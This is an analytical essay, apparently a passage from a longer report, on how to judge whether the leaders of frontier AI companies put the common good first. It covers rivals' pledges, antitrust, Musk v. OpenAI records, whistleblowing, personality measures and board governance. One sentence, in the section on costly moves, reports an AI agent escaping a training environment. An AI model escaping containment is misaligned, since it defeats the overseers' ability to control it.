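This promise was easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, AGI seemed distant, and no rival was close to meeting the condition. That may no longer be true. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years, and many people consider Anthropic safety-conscious and at least level with OpenAI. OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the clause, but Altman's 2026 principles don't repeat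 it, and the company has apparently never said whether Anthropic would qualify.

That question would be worth asking Altman. If he said Anthropic does qualify, he would have to say how far ahead it must get before OpenAI steps aside. If not, he could explain what it lacks, and outsiders could judge whether any real company would ever pass. OpenAI should not score worse for neglecting this clause than companies that never made such a promise, which appear to include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

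In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei concedes that his Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz emphasizes this concession because it weakens the public-interest argument for insisting on first place. A leader who believed it should find it easier to let a careful rival lead.

### Whose competitors would the rules hurt?

Critics say the leading companies ask for regulation because safety rules require staff, lawyers and tests that competitors with less money cannot afford. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, claims in its subtitle that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

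The economics behind the charge are sound, because a fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If every company must spend $20 million a year on compliance, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. Amodei's answer is to exempt small companies. The law and security site Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks for lighter rules for companies that are not at the frontier, and his November proposals cover only companies at or near it, so they would not affect most start-ups.

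The exemption doesn't help the competitors that probably worry Anthropic most, developers of open models that nearly match its own. They would fall under the rules and might be unable to comply however much they spent. Anthropic can make its customers use a model with filters against weapons research, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filters. OpenAI is friendlier towards open models. In *AI policy window*, it recalls signing a letter in support of them and says that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents.

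But these rules are hard on open models because of the same feature that can make those models dangerous. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competition for the day. A safety rule can likewise protect the public and enrich the company that sponsors it. The company's support is therefore weak evidence of good motives, and its profit doesn't show whether the rule is good.

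The timing of the appeals raises the same suspicion. Fudan University observes that Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Warnings about a powerful product can help to sell it. Karpf criticizes Amodei for not being worried enough to delay going public. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. A delay postpones pressure from public shareholders, but a company with that much private money can keep racing.

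### What the law lets rivals agree

Companies that fail to cooperate may also have been following legal advice. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release weaker products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety legally.

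Six days later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports their argument that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement. With the lawsuit pending, statements like Altman's agreement with Amodei and Musk's three-word post carry some risk, which they had not seemed to before. Continuing to make them is therefore slightly stronger evidence that a leader is willing to cooperate, though one who stops may simply be taking legal advice.

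Altman held that safety work need not wait for a waiver. His remark is compatible with Amodei's request because they concern different kinds of work. Each company can test its models, admit evaluators and delay its own releases without an agreement. Courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. A pact on how fast to advance, however, needs legal protection, and OpenAI itself had asked in June for "legal certainty" about collaboration on safety. *AI & Antitrust*, a US Chamber of Commerce publication, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

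Constantin explains that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from competition law in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Nobody had asked the Commission for one covering AI safety.

An AI company might be charged with inviting collusion even if it publicly announced how long it would delay its models for each possible response from OpenAI. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission brought that charge against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, after its chief executive told investors on a call how Valassis would set its prices depending on what its only major rival did. An AI company could reduce the risk by giving its schedule of delays to a regulator or proposing it as legislation.

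The law is therefore a good reason for a company not to sign a private agreement with a competitor, but it doesn't justify refusing outside inspection, lobbying against a rule that would bind everyone, or skipping a precaution the company could take alone.

### Moves that would tell leaders apart

A leader who goes first gives something up without knowing whether others will follow. The best example from these six months is Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular security incident had caused it. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but the pause followed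 an agent's escape from a training environment, so it was partly meant to fix a problem.

Parekh reports Amodei's observation that six weeks is a long delay when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is noisy, and Amodei may not have expected the rise, but investors did not act as though he had given up the company's lead. Better security for the weights also protects the company's most valuable property. The delay would be stronger evidence if a rival used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic and Anthropic then delayed again.

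Accepting verification is a good test only if the company can't easily end it. Karpf points out that Amodei models his evaluators on bank supervisors, who are there because governments require them. Evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill may be outmatched by its staff or hope to work there. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators, so he could no longer dismiss them, although the same would be true of his competitors.

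The third good test is whether a leader supports a rule that would hurt the company more than its rivals. Amodei's waiting period might be such a rule. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of its nearest competitor, and the law imposes a 75-day wait only on models that advance the frontier. Anthropic would have to wait before using its new model for research, while the competitor could keep using its weaker one. In the worst case, Anthropic's lead would shrink to 15 days. If Anthropic were 90 days behind, the same rule would help it catch up, so supporting it would be no sacrifice.

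OpenAI's proposal needs the same scrutiny. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, so the company whose models predict best would be the first to reach a limit based on that score. If that company is OpenAI, its support for an early, specific limit would be impressive. But OpenAI hasn't yet named a specific limit, and a leader can praise the idea without risk until everyone knows whose next model would be stopped.

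## Private records, insiders' testimony and personality measures

A leader who publishes a proposal knows that regulators, recruits and rivals will read it. People have less reason to manage their image in a diary or a text message to a colleague, so private records might show more accurately what they want. Outsiders rarely see such records, but a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026 made public a large collection of them from OpenAI's early years.

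### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. A year later he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the charity's mission to enrich themselves.

In *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg (2026) considered Brockman's diary the most damaging piece of evidence. In late summer 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about the entry at the trial. Brockman explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His stake in OpenAI, for which he had paid nothing, was by then worth close to $30 billion. Molo asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and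 Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

By 6 November 2017 the negotiations had collapsed, and Musk wanted the others to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman's private confession that he was misleading a donor. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also cited an email from that September. In it, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told him that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit.

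OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the November entry and argues that Brockman, who never accepted Musk's terms, was explaining why he should refuse them. This is a natural reading of the sentence about lying, since someone who planned to deceive Musk would have had less reason to avoid a false promise. Brockman also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". But in the same entry he wrote "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicted that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him. OpenAI's post leaves out the question about $1 billion.

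OpenAI's lawyers could use Musk's own messages against him. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a December 2016 email in which he wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move. In September 2017 he proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he added that this would change quickly. When Musk was leaving in 2018, Zilis asked him whether she should stay friendly with OpenAI to keep information flowing. He said yes and that he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. In closing arguments, described in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer Molo said that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had sued because he didn't get his way.

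### What the private records add

Outsiders can learn things from some of the records that the founders did not say publicly. OpenAI launched with a promise to spread its technology widely. A month later Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." So the founders privately saw openness partly as a recruiting tool, although the plan to share less later could also have been a precaution.

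The most revealing document may be a letter that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published. They told Musk that they would give up equity and personal control to work with him, but that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the talks within minutes. They had worked with Altman for nearly two years, but told him that they could not fully trust his judgment because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to minimise. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

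Most of the records allow more than one reading, much like public conduct.

| Private record | Public-spirited reading | Self-interested reading |
|---|---|---|
| Altman to Musk, May 2015: AI can't be stopped, so someone other than Google should build it first | He feared a dangerous monopoly | He wanted to be first and had found a good reason |
| Sutskever and Brockman, September 2017: no one person should control AGI | They feared a dictatorship | They wanted more control themselves |
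| Brockman to Musk, January 2018: "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground" | Doing right also attracts support | Doing right is a way to win |
| Altman to Musk, August 2018: he would take no equity, to stay free of conflicts | He gave up a fortune for the mission | He cared more about power than money, or wanted to reassure a donor |

The first of these, from the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, shows that the wish to beat a rival was part of the plan before the company had a name. In the January 2018 email, Brockman also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He probably meant both sentences. People can want money, control and a good outcome for humanity at once, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the others. Orientation is the relative weight a person gives each aim, so the most useful record would describe a decision in which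 the founders had to give up one to get another.

Altman's refusal of equity is fair evidence against simple greed, but much weaker evidence of how badly he wanted to win. Molo also argued that OpenAI's executives had steered business to companies in which they held stakes, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers accuse OpenAI of deception in close of mega-trial* (2026).

Opposing lawyers choose which records the public sees. A diarist who writes something greedy in only one of every hundred entries would still give them ten damaging quotations in a thousand. The lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* also had to address legal questions, such as whether Musk's gifts came with conditions. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Gonzalez Rogers warned them that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Documents about delaying a launch or refusing compute to a safety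 team would have been more useful for judging orientation, but neither side had much reason to look for them.

The founders also kept some things out of writing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email. Executives who followed the trial will presumably be even more careful, or will write their diaries expecting that a jury might read them. Nobody has published the private papers of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's founders, so ranking OpenAI below those companies on this evidence would penalise it because a co-founder sued.

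### The testimony and the verdict

People who might otherwise have said little also testified under oath at the trial. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a former director, described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. One of OpenAI's lawyers conceded that the company had problems at the time but suggested they were not about safety.

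This testimony is about honesty, which is different from orientation. A leader might lie to colleagues to protect the public, or be completely selfish and candid about it. But dishonesty does make a leader's other statements less credible, including promises about safety. Toner and Sutskever had both lost a power struggle with Altman, so they had inside knowledge but may also have held a grudge. Sutskever had also signed a letter asking for Altman's return, and he told the court he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

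Altman testified that Musk, when asked what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death, said it might pass to his children. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and expert witness for Musk, said that the rewards for building AGI first could make safety secondary. Musk had posted in March that Tesla was developing AGI, and Russell agreed under questioning that, if so, the same incentives would apply to Musk.

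On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the timing issue a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

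The verdict therefore does not settle the dispute between Musk and Altman and Brockman over OpenAI's mission. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect any appeal to stay on the same narrow legal question. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that, at an earlier stage, the judge found emails about the founders' motives "highly suggestive" but insufficient for an order stopping the conversion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no smoking gun after two weeks of testimony.

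### Insiders as witnesses

Most insiders never testify in court. Outsiders hear from them when they resign and explain why, as Saunders, Leike and Coxon did, or when they sign open letters.

A resignation is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because the person gives up a well-paid job. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His willingness to lose the money shows that he meant what he said, but he could still have been wrong about Altman's motives. Employees have to infer a chief executive's motives from the decisions and arguments they see, as Sutskever and Brockman did.

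Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with departing staff. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI also asked staff to keep the agreements secret, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares, but Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI released most former employees from those terms. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic had not threatened earned shares in the same way, but outsiders had still been wrong to assume its former employees were silent because they were content.

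Even without such a clause, an employee has many reasons to keep quiet. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without the company's cooperation, and a foreign worker's visa may depend on the job. Some people stay because they think they can do more good inside, and others want to work in the industry again. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Most signatories of the July 2026 staff letter gave their names, but that letter made no accusations against their employers.

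California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks. A product manager who saw the chief executive overrule the safety team might not qualify for protection.

Counting complaints has the same flaw as counting disclosed incidents, because a company that protects dissent may hear more of it. When Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s, the units with better leadership recorded more errors, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to report them. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that, among more than a thousand American companies, those with more internal whistleblowing reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. So a frontier company with many internal complaints may be healthier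 than one with none. Complaints that staff take to the press are a worse sign, since people often go outside the company after failing to get an answer from it.

An independent body could get around much of this by running the same anonymous survey of staff at every frontier company each year. It might ask whether they had seen leaders overrule a safety objection to meet a launch date, and whether they would feel safe reporting it. A leader could still skew the results by hiring only loyal people, or by hinting that the company's share price depended on the answers.

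### Measuring personality from a distance

Psychologists and management researchers have tried to measure leaders' characters without relying on colleagues' opinions. In *It's All about Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Executives rarely fill in questionnaires about their narcissism, so the researchers used five indirect measures: the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how often press releases named them, how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how far their cash pay and their non-cash pay each exceeded that of the next-highest-paid executive. The five measures were correlated, so the researchers combined them into one score.

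Companies with higher-scoring chief executives changed strategy more, and made more and larger acquisitions. They had bigger gains and bigger losses, but on average their results were no better or worse than other companies'. Investors can reduce their exposure to such swings by owning shares in many companies, but the public has no similar protection from a technology whose worst failures would affect everyone. This finding may therefore matter more in AI than it did in the computer industry.

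But narcissism is a poor substitute for measuring whether a leader puts the common good first, because a narcissist might desperately want to save humanity as long as they got the credit. The individual signs of narcissism also have problems. Angela Carey and colleagues (2015) tested more than 4,800 people and found almost no relationship between narcissism and saying "I". Pay would be misleading at OpenAI, where Altman's lack of equity would make him look modest beside Brockman. Photograph size is easy to manipulate, because any chief executive who has heard of the study can ask for a smaller photograph.

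Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf (2011) designed a test, the *social value orientation slider*, that comes much closer to measuring orientation. In each of its six main items, a person chooses one of nine ways to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In one item, the choices run from 100 for yourself and 50 for the stranger to 85 for each of you. Choosing the equal split over the first option loses you 15 and gives the stranger 35 more. If you give the stranger's money a weight of *w* relative to your own, you would prefer the equal split when 35*w* is more than 15, or *w* is above about 0.43. In another item, the stranger gains exactly what you give up, so only someone with a *w* above 1 would give up as much as possible.

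The score is an angle:

angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for yourself − 50)].

Someone whose choices average 80 for each person scores arctan(30/30), or 45°. Someone who averages 92.5 for themselves and 50 for the stranger scores 0°. Murphy and colleagues call people altruistic if they score above 57.15°, prosocial between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualistic between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°. They call the last group competitive because its members will give up money to leave the stranger with less.

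Each item states exactly what the chooser loses and what the stranger gains, so fear of catastrophe and hope of beating a rival can't influence the answer. Both can influence a company's decision to delay a model.

That is also why the result may not carry over to AI. A chief executive worth billions would not miss 15 dollars, and would gladly give it up knowing that the score would be published. Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman (2009) combined 82 results on whether social value orientation predicts cooperation in experiments. The correlation was about 0.3 overall and about 0.23 when participants played for real money, which explains about 5% of the differences in how they behaved. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) reviewed experiments in which people could share money with a stranger, and found that people gave away a slightly smaller share when the sums were larger. Even the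 largest sums were trivial compared with the value of a lead in AI, and none of the experiments offered anyone power or a place in history.

The slider might still be useful for employees, whom no one has a reason to coach. Researchers could give it anonymously, for real money, to a few hundred at each company and see whether those who rise to senior positions score lower than those who don't. That would provide some evidence about whom a company promotes, but only a little about its chief executive.

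### How governments read their adversaries

Governments have long used spies to help judge the intentions of hostile leaders. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that political leaders relied on vivid personal impressions, especially from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence services relied on what they were trained to count, mostly military capabilities. Neither group paid as much attention to costly signals as signalling theory predicts.

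Personal impressions can be disastrously wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied upon when he had given his word. But Ronald Reagan's impression of Mikhail Gorbachev was a better guide than American intelligence analysis. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev after their meetings, while the analysts were slower to see a change because the Soviet arsenal was still there.

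People who watch AI companies seem to divide in a similar way. Employees, investors and interviewers who have spent time with a chief executive talk about character, while researchers who have not met any of them count chips and models. A company's chips show what it could do, not what its leader intends. But personal impressions are easier to manipulate than counts of hardware, so the people with the best access may also be the easiest to fool. They can help guard against this by deciding before a meeting which answers or later actions would change their minds.

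### When leaders misjudge themselves

All of these methods assume that leaders have a true motive and know what it is, which may be false. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes their own story tells it more convincingly. Whether or not he was right about evolution, experiments show that self-interest can bias people's judgment without their noticing.

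Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Participants also earned a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded, which gave them a reason to be objective. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Participants who learned their roles first also tended to expect a judge to favour their own side. They sincerely believed their judgments of what was fair, but they had read the file while already wanting one side to win.

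AI leaders judge the evidence about danger, rivals and public benefit after years of wanting one company to win. In 2017 Musk feared that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, while Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would. All three saw the danger of someone else having control, and all three may have been sincere.

Sutskever and Brockman did catch one such mistake. In their September letter, they admitted that they had let the idea of making money in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this had kept them from objecting sooner to Musk's control. Brockman's diary shows that he was thinking about money around that time, but he and Sutskever said they realised only during the negotiation how much it had been affecting what they did. Even someone who could have read all of Brockman's thoughts that summer would have found both the billion dollars and the good of humanity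 among them, and would still have had to guess which mattered more to him.

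## Who can overrule the leaders: measuring governance quality

If leaders can misjudge their own motives, it makes sense for somebody else to be able to stop them. A leader who accepts this gives up some power to pursue winning, so a company's governance might also indicate whether its leader puts the common good first.

How much a leader gives up by accepting the board's authority depends on how likely the board is to use it. Suppose a leader expects to face one decision in which caution would lose the company 100. If there is a 30% chance that the board would insist on caution, the expected loss from accepting its authority is 30. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is 1, which a selfish leader would happily accept to impress recruits.

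An outsider can examine any power to overrule a company's leaders by asking who can stop a release, what those people know, who appoints and removes them, and whether they have ever acted against the leaders' wishes. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which also has an internal Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which is owned by the listed company Alphabet.

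| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board above them | The company's leaders, or a safety committee of the foundation's board | Executives at Google DeepMind and Google, and nobody else as far as outsiders know |
| What do they know? | Mostly what is in the company's own risk reports | Reports from staff, plus whatever the committee asks for | Not public |
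| Who appoints and removes them? | The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the other three seats | The foundation chooses the company's directors and fills its own vacancies | Alphabet's management and board, with two founders holding most shareholder votes |
| Have they overruled the leaders? | No known case | Once, in 2023, and the chief executive was back within five days | No known case |

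### Anthropic's legal form and its trust

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status mostly gives directors permission to be public-spirited. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Musk's price for Twitter was so high that the directors had to accept it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that objection, but they could also have taken the money, and only shareholders can sue them for balancing the interests badly. OpenAI's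 operating company is a public benefit corporation, as are the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Musk's xAI was one too, but quietly dropped the status in 2024.

Anthropic considered the form inadequate because it doesn't make directors accountable to anyone but shareholders, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company. The trust has five seats, one of them empty this autumn. Its members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

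Until October 2026, outsiders could not read the rules of Anthropic's trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) argued that a company claiming to serve humanity should tell humanity who controls it. Anthropic published the trust agreement later that month with its registration statement.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees objected, they would normally have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss him, and by then the model could easily have been released.

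Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' AI makes the danger unavoidable anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a good place for a veto, because a leader who badly wants to win will find that argument convincing. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as relying "heavily" on the argument.

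The trust also has less control of the board than its four of seven seats suggest. Electing one of its four directors takes additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats by itself. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties, loops found, so by leaving the seat empty the trustees gave the deciding vote in those ties to the person they were supposed to oversee.

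The trustees choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic had put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from the usual stock exchange rule that committee members be independent. The notice gives management time to object, though not the power to block an appointment. In August one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company, but a trustee who might want a job there has less reason to antagonize its management.

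### What the stock market listing changed

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders received a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. This share lets them elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted that founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still share in that controlling vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei also holds permanent rights to vote the shares of two charities. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, which is evidence against greed, but they would still control the vote after doing so.

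The founders' special share will disappear once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

Until then, the founders may be able to overrule the trust. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, and a trust with no way to remove a reckless trustee would be dangerous. Employees have their own class of voting shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the trust is weakest when founders and employees agree that the company deserves to win, which is the situation critics worry about.

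Ordinary shareholders can do little to defend the trust. Sharma reports that outside investors can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Anthropic expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so even if only half its shares count towards the threshold, 10% of those would be worth about $75 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also sue, so apart from a few very large investors, enforcement depends on the trustees and the people they oversee.

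Sharma also recommends that boards work out whether they could afford a 90-day delay, since a right to stop a launch is useless if stopping would bankrupt the company. According to Zinner's figures, Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the year from 30 September, or roughly $17 billion for 90 days, and the share sale alone raised about $117 billion. Lack of cash would be a poor excuse for overruling a safety objection. However, some of Google's promised funding depends on revenue targets that Anthropic blacked out, so outsiders can't tell how much money a long delay might put at risk.

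### OpenAI's foundation and advisory group

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors agreed to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. On paper, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two.

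OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of staff that reviews tests of dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove that power. An advisory group whose members work for the chief executive can help find problems, but it can't stop the chief executive from ignoring them.

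Under the agreement with the states, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule OpenAI's leaders by halting a release, even one that the company's safety framework would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the company's board when the new structure took effect. Most of the foundation's other directors, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. The committee also needs to know when the leaders reject a recommendation. To show that the committee learns of these rejections, OpenAI could publish how often they happen and what the committee then decided.

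There is no public evidence that the committee has stopped a launch that Altman wanted. News reports on the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra didn't suggest that the committee forced it.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and that Google had turned them down. The founders apparently worried about a profit-seeking company controlling very powerful AI. They may also have wanted to run their own affairs, as founders of acquired companies often do.

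Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety and responsibility, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any of them can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. The institute recommends an executive risk officer, an independent audit and clear rules about who decides.

Google's management can overrule Google DeepMind's leaders, and Alphabet's board can overrule Google's management. Google's management could use this power to speed up a release as easily as to delay one. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes, and no independent trust or foundation has a say. Google DeepMind would therefore get full marks on a measure based only on whether someone can overrule the laboratory's head, even though nobody in the chain has a special duty to the public.

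Google DeepMind's leaders are hard to judge because Google can overrule them. If the lab releases a model too early, its leaders may have wanted to, or Google may have overruled their objections. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer superiors, so it is easier to attribute such a decision to them.

### Five days in November 2023

A board with a duty to the public has used its power against the head of a frontier company only once. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. On 17 November, four of the board's six members, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, fired him for not being "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

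The directors gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever signed their letter. Altman returned as chief executive on 21 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

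OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company was worth little without its staff, and the staff could leave. Many of them admired Altman, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, which his dismissal put at risk. They had no formal vote on who ran the company, but their power to leave let them decide it. Anthropic's employees now have some formal votes, though it isn't clear that the company's trust would do better than OpenAI's board in a conflict with Amodei if most employees threatened to resign.

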